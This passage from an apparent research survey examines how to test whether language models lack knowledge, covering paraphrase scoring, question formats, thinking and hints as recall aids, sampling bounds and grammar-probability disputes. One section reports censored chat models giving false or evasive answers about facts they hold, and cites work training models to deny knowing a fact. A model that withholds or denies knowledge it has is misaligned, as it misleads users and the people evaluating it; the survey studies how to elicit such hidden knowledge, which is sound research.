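Their alternative, ParaEval, uses another language model to write up to five paraphrases of every option, right or wrong. If aᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is the original wording of option i and aᵢ⁽¹⁾, aᵢ⁽²⁾ and so on are its paraphrases, the option's score is that of its most probable wording:

score(i) = the highest log P(aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ | q) over all wordings j

With ParaEval, the gaps between the English and Spanish models on MMLU shrank to about half a point, and the 4.4-point gap on HellaSwag became a 1.3-point lead for the back-translated model. This is good evidence that wording caused most of the original gaps, but it assumes that translation left the knowledge in the training text intact. In support of that assumption, the smallest English and Spanish models scored 33.1% and 33.2% when Janeiro and colleagues turned ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, into open questions.

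Better wording does not always reveal more knowledge. Replacing only the right answers with their most probable paraphrases raised the smallest English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points, but replacing only the wrong answers lowered it by about 12. With paraphrases for every option, that model's score on HellaSwag fell from 44.4% to 41.3%. The model apparently earned some of its original points because awkward wording made wrong options easy to reject. ParaEval therefore removes an error that can raise or lower a score, and a model that still scores low under it is more likely to lack the knowledge.

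### The same knowledge in several formats

Scores on multiple choice and other formats often differ greatly, but the questions are not always comparable. *EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026) tested 12 models on 871 art history questions in seven formats. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.6% on multiple choice and 23.9% on filling in blanks without a word list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% on multiple choice and 6.2% on finding the wrong words in a text.

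Spinaci and colleagues conclude that multiple choice overestimates what models can reliably do with their knowledge of art. This is a reasonable warning to users, but the score gaps between formats do not measure missing knowledge. Each format had its own questions, and the formats other than multiple choice were all in Italian. If the main difficulty were producing an answer instead of recognising it, a list of words to choose from should have made the fill-in-the-blank questions easier. Yet average accuracy was about 55% with a list and 57% without one, although the grading was also stricter with a list. When models had to add a short justification to their answers to the same questions with a list, their scores changed by between −35 and +41 points, so the scores depended a lot on how well each model coped with the task.

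A fairer comparison asks the same questions in each format. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false statements, fill-in-the-blank sentences and open questions. Each item had three wordings in each format, and a model had to get at least two of them right to solve the item in that format. The open model GLM4-9B solved 63% of the items as true-or-false statements, 48% as multiple choice, 27% as open questions and 25% as fill-in-the-blank sentences.

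Guessing explains a large part of these differences. The true-or-false score falls to 25% when corrected for a 50% chance level, about the same as the scores for the formats without options. The multiple-choice score stays at 30% or more after correction, so the options still appear to help. Liu and colleagues report that the model solved 77% of the items in at least one format, but that figure includes many lucky guesses. A model that answered at random would solve half the items on the true-or-false statements alone.

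GLM4-9B solved 25% of the items by filling in the blank, but only 12% in all four formats. Guessing seldom produces the right answer to a fill-in-the-blank question, so the model probably knew most of these answers, yet it missed more than half of the same items in at least one other format. Faulty rewrites may explain some of these failures, since human reviewers judged that about 8% of the rewrites they checked had not preserved the answer.

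After further training on multiple-choice questions about other items, GLM4-9B's multiple-choice score rose from 48% to 53%, but its score on open questions did not change and its score on fill-in-the-blank questions fell by two points. The model had apparently become better at multiple choice without becoming better at producing the answers.

These comparisons assume that the model stores each fact once and that some formats retrieve it better than others. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) challenge this assumption in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. They followed 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, through the training of an open 7-billion-parameter model and tested each fact in six formats. If every format drew on the same stored fact, then once the model could retrieve a fact in one format, it should also retrieve it in any other format it had already learned to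 handle. In 48% of the 1,031 fact and format pairs they could test, the model had not done so by the expected point. Facts the model first learned to produce usually carried over to other formats, but facts it first learned to recognise often did not.

Elhelo and colleagues also searched four other models for small groups of components that mattered for one fact in one format. In one of the models, switching off such a group lowered accuracy on countries' languages by 29% to 89% in the chosen format, and by no more than 8% for the same fact in other formats. Their search method favored groups with this property, so the result shows that the formats can be separated, but not that the model holds a complete copy of the fact for each one. An intervention could therefore stop a model from using a fact in multiple choice but leave the fact available in other formats.

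## Can a model recognise facts that it fails to produce?

Language models often pick out an answer that they failed to produce. They may have encoded the answer without being able to recall it, or they may just be good at working out which option fits. A recognition test cannot distinguish these explanations by itself. Two studies from 2026 therefore also measured what models produce with some help. Calderon and colleagues supplied the text that surrounds a fact on Wikipedia, and Xia and colleagues supplied the first letter of a word.

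### Encoded facts that plain questions miss

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 Wikipedia facts, with ten questions about each. One fact is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two passage questions test encoding, using the opening of the band's article up to Paterson's name. Four plain questions test knowledge. Two of these are direct and ask for the bassist, and two are reversed and ask for the band. The other four are multiple-choice versions of the plain questions.

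The researchers collected eight answers to every question from each of 13 models, with and without thinking (intermediate text that the model writes before it answers). A model passed a task or question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. The researchers counted a fact as encoded if the model passed either passage task, and as known if it passed all four plain questions.

The passage tasks always ran with thinking turned off, so that a model could not reason its way to a fact it had not stored. These are the results for five of the models, as percentages of all facts.

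| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled either way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly all the facts, but without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro could not recall 26% of the facts and GPT-5 could not recall 34%. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not otherwise recall.

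A wrong answer therefore has different likely causes in different models. Of the facts that GPT-5 did not know even with thinking, it had failed to encode about a quarter. Gemma 3 1B, which has one billion parameters, had failed to encode about 87%. Larger Gemma models had encoded far more facts, but the share of facts that they had encoded and could not recall also rose, from 13% in the smallest model to about 32% in the largest. These results cover fairly prominent facts from a source that developers are likely to favour in training, and Calderon and colleagues caution that other material may give different results.

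### Passing one task or passing four

Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any task about any fact, and the results are independent. It would pass at least one of two passage tasks for 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²), but all four plain questions for only 66% (0.9⁴). This is close to GPT-5's result, even though all the tasks in the example are equally hard.

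In practice the effect is smaller, because results for the same fact tend to be correlated. GPT-5's scores give some idea of its size. Under the full definition, GPT-5 recalled about 65% of the facts it had encoded, but it passed both direct questions for 82.9% of them. Testing only the direction used in the passage tasks therefore removes about half of the shortfall. The remaining 17-point gap is between passing both of two questions and passing either of two tasks, so the passage itself probably accounts for somewhat less than that.

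Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between formal and conversational wordings in any of 104 comparisons, so the two wordings were about equally hard on average. A model could still pass one wording and fail the other on particular facts, which the definition would then count as unknown.

The passages could also inflate the encoding figures. They have a median length of 100 words, and a capable model may infer a missing name from them without having stored the fact. To prevent this, the researchers told the model that chose the missing words to avoid guessable ones, such as the country in a sentence placing an airline in Johannesburg. Automatic checks for ambiguity and difficulty then removed almost two thirds of the 33,709 candidates. Later, the researchers checked by hand 237 facts for which four strong models had all failed the same question, and discarded 43.

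The researchers' other checks also support the figures. When they raised the threshold from 50% to 99%, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, so these models were not just getting the answer right occasionally. Two different grading models agreed on 98.2% of a sample of responses. Fewer than 0.5% of facts were known without thinking but not encoded, so the passage tasks seldom missed a fact that a model could easily recall.

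None of these checks rules out good guessing, because a model can make the same good guess every time. Gemma 3 1B passed the passage tasks for only 14% of facts, which suggests that a weak model cannot infer the answer from most passages, but a stronger model can infer more. A tester could measure how often a model guesses correctly by using passages about events after its training data ended, because every correct answer would have to be a guess.

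### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues used visits to a fact's Wikipedia page as a rough measure of how common the fact is. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the common facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the rare ones. Plain questions about obscure subjects will therefore underestimate how many facts such a model has encoded. Smaller models such as Gemma 3 4B had much larger gaps in encoding, so the older view that models fail on rare facts because they never stored them may still be right for these models.

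Models that have learned "A is B" often fail the reversed question, which asks what B is. This weakness is called the reversal curse. GPT-5 passed both reversed questions for 74% of the facts it had encoded, about nine percentage points lower than for direct questions, and 11 of the other 12 models also did worse on reversed questions. With multiple choice, the disadvantage disappeared, and nine models did better on the reversed versions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and that only recall fails.

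Recognising the right answer to a multiple-choice question does not show that a model has stored a link from the question to the answer. A question about which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, for example, has to list Oasis among its options. A model that can recall the club from the band, but not the band from the club, could check where each listed band played its first gig and choose Oasis.

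Training experiments also suggest that models may store the two directions of a fact separately. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traced failures on reversed questions to the order in which the training text presents the two items. The models had learned how inverse relations work, and training on both orders made their forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that models learned to answer in reverse only if training explicitly made them predict the item that normally comes first. The models' hidden states were more consistent with two separate entries than with a single fact readable in either direction. A claim that a model lacks a fact should therefore specify the direction of the question.

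### Thinking as an aid to recall

Thinking helped most where plain recall was weakest. It narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from nine points to two, and Gemini 3 Pro's gap between common and rare facts from 21 points to 13. This is surprising at first, because a question such as where Oasis first played requires no reasoning.

Calderon and colleagues found that, in most of the models trained to think, thinking increased the share of questions that the model answered correctly almost every time. In these models, thinking therefore does more than make answers more varied, which would only raise the chance that one of them is right. Thinking probably helps mainly with retrieval rather than with deducing answers from other facts, because it recovered less than 20% of the facts that models had not encoded, compared with 40% to 65% of encoded ones. This comparison is not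 decisive, since a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts from which it could deduce it.

The Gemma models were not specially trained to think, and the researchers only prompted them to reason step by step. With this prompt, the models answered more questions correctly on occasion but fewer consistently. Adding such a prompt when testing a small model may therefore lower its score.

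In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of thinking by switching it on and off in three models. They drew 100 answers to each question and counted the questions with at least one correct answer. Thinking increased this count in every model and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on one set of questions.

Part of the benefit of thinking comes from the extra computation. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on one set of questions was 20.6% without thinking and 26.2% when the researchers replaced its thinking text with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. More filler helped only up to a point and never matched real thinking.

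The content of the thinking text matters too, because related facts help the model recall the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking turned off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. The researchers then turned thinking off and gave the model its own list with the statement about the tenth king removed. It still answered correctly, but filler of similar length did not help.

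Thinking can also mislead a model. On one set of questions, 41.4% of the thinking texts that contained only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Question difficulty explains some of this gap, but a smaller gap remained between answers to the same question.

If a model's users can turn thinking on, failing a test with thinking turned off is weak evidence that the model lacks a fact. A test with default thinking may also miss facts the model knows. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares four reasoning models with and without an added instruction to think step by step, and concludes that, by default, such models do not recall facts as well as they could.

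### Words that need a first letter

Xia and colleagues gave six open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families 1,503 English and 903 Chinese definitions and asked for the word each one defined. They reworded the definitions so that a model could not answer by matching a dictionary entry it had memorised. Each model had 21 attempts at every word, one with greedy decoding and 20 with sampling. Depending on the model, all 21 attempts failed for 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese words, which were harder by design.

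When a model failed to produce a word, the researchers asked it to choose the word from four options, shown in four different orders. They counted the word as recognised if the model chose correctly at least three times, and as not recognised if it did so at most once. Models recognised about 11 English words for every one they did not. In Chinese, the ratio was about five to one.

These ratios depend heavily on the wrong options. When the researchers replaced the right word with another that roughly fitted the definition, models consistently chose the replacement in 28% to 41% of cases, so models can often pick an option from the definition alone. When the right word was available, models chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the replacement. Harder wrong options lowered the ratios to 5.7 to 1 in English and 3.2 to 1 in Chinese. When four of the models also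 had to define the word correctly, the ratios fell to 3.9 to 1 and 1.7 to 1.

Xia and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a test without options, in which they gave the model the word's first letter, or its first character in Chinese. Qwen2.5-72B produced "unilateralism" when given the letter u, but not when given another 20 attempts or a wrong letter instead. Without these comparisons, the extra try or any letter at all could have explained its success. The model's own reports gave no sign that it had the word. When allowed to answer that the word was on the tip of its tongue, it answered "isolationism" again, and after the researchers rejected that answer, it replied that it did not know the word.

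The same comparison across 5,178 failures gave these rates of success in at least one attempt.

| Help given | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, 20 more attempts | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct hint thus added about 50 points more in English, and 30 more in Chinese, than another round of attempts did. The researchers also checked whether the letter merely told the model which of several suitable words they wanted. Human annotators judged that only 330 of the 640 English definitions pointed to a single word, but the hint added about 50 points for those 330 too.

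With the hint, the models also produced 49% of the English words and 25% of the Chinese words that they had failed to recognise. The English figure is based on only 159 cases, but it shows that a model may still know a word after failing to produce it 21 times and then failing to recognise it.

### Retrieval or search

A first letter could help a model produce a word it had almost retrieved from the definition, or it could let the model search the words starting with that letter for one that fits. In the second case, the model has the word in its vocabulary and can match it to the definition, but may not be able to produce it from the definition alone.

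Xia and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving the same kind of hint for other targets. Given the first letter of an invented word, the models produced that word in none of 1,600 English cases, so they were not just assembling strings of letters. Given the first letter of a decoy, a real but incorrect word, they produced the decoy in 14% to 21% of English cases. The models produced the right word 2.0 to 2.9 times as often as the decoy in English and 1.6 to 2.0 times as often in Chinese.

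But a search through real words would also miss invented ones, and it would favour the right word because that word usually fits the definition better. The most informative comparison used only decoys that fitted about as well as the right word. In English, the models still produced the right word in 62% of cases and the decoy in 33%. This result is based on 44 definitions, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 8 to 48 percentage points. In Chinese, there was no clear difference. The researchers say that settling the question would require reading the word from the model's hidden states before giving the hint.

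The distinction matters less for a claim that a model lacks a fact than for a theory of memory, because the model produces the word either way. Someone who does not know the answer will usually not know its first letter, but can try all 26 letters and would then have to find the right word among many wrong ones.

It is less clear how well this kind of hint works for facts. The low recovery rate of 2% may be misleading, because 90 of the 300 facts were products of two-digit numbers, and knowing the first digit of a product is not much help in calculating the rest. Each model failed on about 100 of the 300 facts, so multiplications may make up most of the failures. Three of the four models tested still recognised most of the answers they had failed to produce. For the multiplications, they may have estimated the product and ruled out the wrong options without having stored the answer. *On the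 Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a better test for facts, which compares the effect of supplying the first token of the right answer with the effect of supplying equally probable first tokens from wrong answers of the same type.

### What repeated sampling can rule out

Xia and colleagues also show how little a run of failures proves. If a model gives the right answer with probability p on each sampled attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest probability that n failures leave open at 95% confidence:

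highest p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failed attempts | Highest probability still possible |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A model that fails 20 times in a row may still give the right answer in about one attempt in seven. In practice, a second round of 20 attempts recovered 11% of the English words that the model had failed to produce in the first. To rule out a 1% chance of a right answer, a tester would need 299 failures in a row.

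Such small probabilities can matter because further training may increase them. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can turn rare correct answers into reliable ones without adding new knowledge. The method only works if the model occasionally produces the right answer during training and someone can tell which answers are right.

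The limits in the table apply only to the prompt and settings the tester used. Qwen2.5-72B failed to produce "unilateralism" in 40 samples without a hint, which puts its probability for that prompt below about 7%. Given the letter u as a hint, it succeeded in all 20 samples, which by the same arithmetic puts the probability at 86% or more. Taking more samples in one format therefore cannot replace testing in another. Gekhman and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models had encoded a fact but still failed to produce it after very many attempts.

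Many attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. A model that picks at random among 50 plausible years has an 87% chance of naming the right one at least once in 100 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk in one of their two sets of questions by choosing types of fact with many possible answers. When a question has only a few possible answers, the tester can check how often the model gives each wrong one. If the right year appears no more often than the years around it, the model is probably guessing.

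## Does the chat format hide knowledge that raw text or probabilities show?

Developers train chat models to favour some replies over others, and on certain subjects this training makes the correct answer improbable without erasing it from the model's parameters. Answering a chat question also requires skills that continuing a text does not, and small models often lack them. In both cases, giving the model raw text to continue, or comparing the probabilities it assigns to whole sentences, may reveal knowledge that a chat test missed.

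### Facts that censored models withhold

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues compared several ways of questioning the Chinese models that deflect questions about Tiananmen Square. They started with 960 questions on 12 politically sensitive subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately in chat. They tuned their methods on ten of these and tested them on the other 90. For each question, they drew reference facts from 20 answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which does not censor these subjects. They kept facts that appeared in at least three answers and passed a check by another model, which left more than 1,500 in total. For a question about symbols that people in China use to remember the 1989 protests, the facts include candles, the Goddess of Democracy and the image of Tank Man.

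Each model answered every question ten times in each format, and a grading model recorded which facts each answer mentioned, contradicted or left out. The researchers counted a fact as mentioned if more of the ten answers stated it correctly than contradicted it, and as contradicted if the reverse was true. Besides ordinary chat, they tried raw completion, few-shot prompting and honesty fine-tuning. For few-shot prompting, they placed 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions earlier in the conversation. For honesty fine-tuning, they trained the model further on honest replies about unrelated subjects. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-8B as percentages of all facts.

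| Format | Qwen3-32B, mentioned | Qwen3-32B, contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B, mentioned | Qwen3-VL-8B, contradicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 68.8 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
| Raw completion | 85.1 | 7.5 | 60.9 | 22.1 |
| Few-shot prompting | 85.9 | 8.3 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3 | 16.6 | 73.2 | 20.2 |

The smaller model's answers included about a quarter of the facts in ordinary chat and almost three quarters after honesty fine-tuning. The training examples did not cover the censored subjects, so they could not have supplied these facts. So the model could produce more than 60% of the facts it had seemed to lack in chat. A few may have been guesses, since candles are an obvious way to remember the dead, but a model is unlikely to guess a detail like the Goddess of Democracy.

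Counting refusals separately would have caught little of this. Qwen3-32B refused in only 6.4% of its chat answers, but 36.6% of them contradicted at least one fact. For the smaller model, the figures were 17.6% and 45.4%. Even a version of the smaller model with its refusals removed mentioned only 42.5% of the facts over ten answers, probably because much of the censorship consisted of false or evasive statements. Thinking helps models recall many facts they otherwise miss, but it raised Qwen3-32B's share of facts mentioned only from 68.8% to 74.2%. A gain this small would be expected if training had suppressed the answers and recall was not the main problem.

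The size of the gap depends on the choice of questions. The selection scored falsehoods lower than refusals, so it favoured questions that drew a mix of false and truthful answers over ones the model always refused. It also picked questions on which Qwen3-32B did badly in chat, so the gap for that model is probably larger than it would be on an average censored question. But this cannot explain the gains in models that were not used in the selection. With raw completion, the share of facts mentioned rose from 26.1% to 86.7% for DeepSeek-R1, from 41.3% to 91.7% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 39.5% to 80.5% for Qwen3.5-397B.

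The effect of the chat template itself is harder to isolate, because the raw text also introduced a different, more factual speaker, and the completions were longer than chat answers, which left room for more facts. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the completions also contradicted fewer facts. Few-shot prompting helped even when the earlier exchanges were random conversations unrelated to truthfulness, and further training on ordinary instructions also made answers more truthful. The censorship seems to be strongest when a model answers a question as an assistant with no earlier conversation.

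No method removed all the false answers. At best, Qwen3-32B still contradicted 7.5% of the facts and the smaller model 20.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-4.1 mini. The best method differed between the two models. On the smaller model, few-shot prompting alone found half the facts and missed many that honesty fine-tuning brought out. The facts still missing could be censored or unknown, and Casademunt and colleagues mention stronger censorship and lower ability as possible reasons for the smaller model's low scores.

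The researchers could tell from the start that the models had some of the knowledge, because the models occasionally answered truthfully. Most people who test whether a model lacks knowledge don't have this advantage. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) instead made sure the models had the knowledge by training them to use a fact in their replies, such as the user's gender, and to deny knowing it when asked.

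### A dispute about grammar

Developers have no reason to train models to hide what they have learned about grammar, but researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the same models' grammar. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The sentences covered eight constructions, and half contained an error. Each model judged every sentence ten times.

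The models were right 57.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They answered yes in 74.7% of cases, and none did better than chance on the incorrect sentences. One model, text-davinci-003, answered yes 89.1% of the time, so it accepted nearly all the sentences, correct or incorrect. When the models judged the same sentence repeatedly, almost two in ten answers differed from the more common one. Eighty native speakers did about as well as the models on correct sentences and much better on incorrect ones. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had learned neither the relevant rules of grammar nor the meaning of the words.

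Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that this task also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. They paired sentences that differed only in the feature under test, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and checked which one the model gave a higher probability. The models scored at or near 100% on every construction except centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another, and people scored only 47.1% on those sentences. The less probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the fewer people accepted it, with a correlation of 0.74 for text-davinci-002 and 0.67 for text-davinci-003.

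They also repeated the original task with the exact instructions given to the human participants, which asked for one of two letters. The bias towards yes disappeared in three of four models, but the accuracy of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 stayed near chance. The newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people. The conclusion about text-davinci-003 depended almost entirely on the format, because the model could hardly tell correct from incorrect sentences when asked but almost always gave the correct sentence of a pair the higher probability.

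Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) answered in *Reply to Hu et al* that choosing the better of two sentences is a different task from judging one sentence alone. If probability reflects grammar, they argued, some threshold should separate correct sentences from incorrect ones. The best threshold they could find classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, about the same as when the models were asked to judge the sentences. They added that less than half of the new test material came from the original study, and that in the repeated task, a reply that merely continued the test sentence and ended in the letter C had been graded as correct.

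### Why probabilities need a matched comparison

The threshold test can also mislead, because a correct sentence can be less probable than an incorrect one even if the model has learned the rule that separates them. A sentence's probability falls with every added word, and one of the correct sentences in the original study is 26 words long. Rare words and unusual subjects also lower the probability.

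Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, work this out formally. They treat a written sentence as the result of two things, the message that the writer wants to express and whether the writer makes an error. Let P(m) be the probability of the message, ε the chance of an error and K the number of different errors possible. If there is one correct way to express each message, then, leaving out some small terms,

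P(correct sentence) ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(sentence with one particular error) ≈ P(m) × ε × (1 − ε)/K

Dividing the first line by the second gives K/ε. The probability of the message has cancelled out, so a matched pair isolates the effect of grammar. If one sentence in a hundred contains an error and ten errors are possible (invented numbers), the correct sentence is 1,000 times as probable as its partner. For two sentences with different messages, m and m′, the ratio is

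P(m)/P(m′) × K/ε

and the incorrect sentence comes out ahead if its message is more than 1,000 times as common. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". The first sentence is incorrect, but people on Earth seldom write about more than one moon.

In their tests, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B preferred the correct sentence in about 80% of matched pairs. When the researchers mixed all the sentences together, a random correct sentence scored higher than a random incorrect one at most 75% of the time, even after they adjusted for length and word frequency. So the poor result of the threshold test does not show that the models lack the rules. But 80% is well short of perfect, and the near-perfect scores on the 80 original sentences may not hold for grammar in general.

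Researchers still disagree on this point. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* that differences in probability are not a reliable guide to how a model represents grammar. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as knowing a rule. The models of 2022 and early 2023 could not reliably report whether a sentence was correct. But a model that nearly always gives the correct sentence of a matched pair a higher probability has learned something that tracks the rule, even if that is a shallow pattern in word order.

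The probability a language model gives the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" depends on how often people write about Oasis, so it means little until it is compared with the probability of the same sentence naming another Manchester club. Without such a comparison, a low probability for a true sentence is no evidence that the model lacks the fact.

### What a question demands of a small model

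The objection to asking models for judgements predates the grammar dispute. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrate it with the words "The keys to the cabinet". A tester can compare the probabilities the model gives to "are" and "is" as the next word, or quote the words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that did the second task perfectly would give the same probabilities as in the first, but its training doesn't guarantee that.

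Hu and Levy compared the probabilities that six models assigned to text with the models' answers to three kinds of question. Three of the models were from OpenAI and three were small ones from Google. The tasks were predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two words ("arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judging a single sentence, and choosing the better of two sentences. The probabilities nearly always gave better results than the answers. The further a task was from predicting the next word, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. Models that did better than chance also answered more accurately when they saw both sentences of a pair than when they judged one alone. Hu and Levy concluded that a failure to answer such questions is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a linguistic rule. However, they tested only three kinds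 of question and did not try giving the models worked examples, which might have narrowed the gap.

Hu and Frank found that small models usually lose the most from such extra demands, but the pattern did not always hold in the 13 open base models they tested, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The Pythia and OLMo models scored near 50% when asked about grammar, whatever their size. On trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, the effect of size was not statistically clear.

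Training had a similar effect to size. The researchers measured one 7-billion-parameter model's word prediction at ten points in its training, both directly and by asking the model questions. The direct measure rose early and levelled off, while the answers kept improving for longer. Someone who tested the model halfway through training by asking it questions would have underestimated what it had learned. All 13 models were base models with no training in answering questions, so the gaps are probably larger than in chat models of the same size.

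### Does the gap persist in newer models?

The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. Since then the gap has narrowed, and in large models it has sometimes reversed. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) compared the two methods in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, using 1,048 matched pairs of sentences and 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared probabilities, while larger models did better when asked.

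Models scored high on both methods, but the methods agreed only weakly beyond chance about particular sentences. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25. A model could therefore fail on a sentence pair by one method and pass by the other. This is a problem for any claim about a specific piece of knowledge, because similar average scores can hide different failures.

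Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities. If so, the answers should predict that model's probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random starting point. The researchers found no sign of this. The models may use partly different knowledge to answer questions about grammar than to write sentences, but a null result cannot establish that.

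The latest comparison, Pasternak's *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026), uses a harder kind of sentence. It tested 17 instruction-trained models with up to 35 billion parameters on which word to stress. If someone asks whom Phil gave a book to, a natural answer is "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR", not "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". The test had 282 such pairs, each in eight styles of emphasis such as capitals, bold and italics. All 17 models scored above chance when Pasternak compared the probabilities they gave the two sentences. When asked to choose between the sentences, the small models did poorly, but the largest Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, reached 95.3%, far above its score with probabilities. Yes-or-no questions about single sentences, the format of the original grammar study, gave the worst results overall.

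Pasternak suggests that probabilities did worse in strong models because these models rarely write stressed words unprompted. Both sentences of a pair are then improbable, which makes comparing their probabilities noisy. This rarity does not matter when the model only has to choose between sentences it has been shown. To test this explanation, he marked the stress with random strings of symbols, which models would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell more for probabilities than for choices, even after he accounted for probabilities having started out more accurate in many models. The number of cases in which choosing clearly beat probabilities rose from five to twelve.

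This matters beyond grammar because chat training deliberately makes some kinds of text improbable. Pasternak proposes similar tests with socially unacceptable language and plainly false statements. The same might be true of hazardous instructions, so a tester should not assume that a model's probabilities show everything that its choices from a list would show. Nobody in these studies tested that.

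Better prompts can also help weaker models judge whether sentences are grammatical. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) gives models an explanation of the relevant grammar rule, written by a language model, before asking for a judgement. With the explanation, the gap between two stronger and three weaker models in English, Chinese and Russian shrank from 13.0 to 10.4 percentage points. It shrank to 5.8 points when the models also reasoned step by step. This is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because the weaker models may have learned the rules from the explanation. Before claiming that a model lacks the knowledge, a tester would want to see the effect of step-by-step reasoning alone.

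Outsiders can compare the probabilities of whole sentences only if a model's provider makes them available, and for most commercial models they are not available. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped giving users arbitrary token probabilities from one of the last of its models that offered them. Outsiders testing such models mostly have to ask the model directly, which is less of a disadvantage with the largest models now than in 2023.

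### When raw text shows less than chat

Raw completion can also make a chat model look more ignorant than it is, because a model that knows the fact may continue the sentence in another valid way. Its score is the product of two probabilities:

P(right venue) = P(names a venue) × P(right venue, if it names one)

Suppose a model continues "Oasis played their first gig" with a venue in 20% of samples and with a date or a supporting act in the rest. If 90% of the venues it names are the Boardwalk, the correct answer, it scores 18% (the numbers are invented). Asked in a chat where the band played their first gig, the model would name a venue nearly every time and could score close to 90%. To separate how often the model names a venue from how often that venue is correct, the tester can leave out completions that name no venue, or use text scoring to compare the venues directly.

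The censored models showed a similar effect. Over ten answers, Qwen3-32B mentioned almost the same share of facts with raw completion (85.1%) as with few-shot prompting (85.9%). But a single raw completion mentioned only 53.5% on average, against 72.3% for a single few-shot answer. Raw completions evidently varied more in which facts they covered. In the larger models, they often began with an accurate answer and then drifted to other questions. A tester who took one raw completion per question would have missed many facts that a few more samples would have shown.

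A single answer can leave out facts in chat too. GPT-4.1 mini, which supplied the reference facts, mentioned 82.0% of them in an average answer and 97.8% across ten answers. Its average answer left out about 18% of the facts even though it certainly had them, so an omission is much weaker evidence of ignorance than a wrong answer to a question about that fact.

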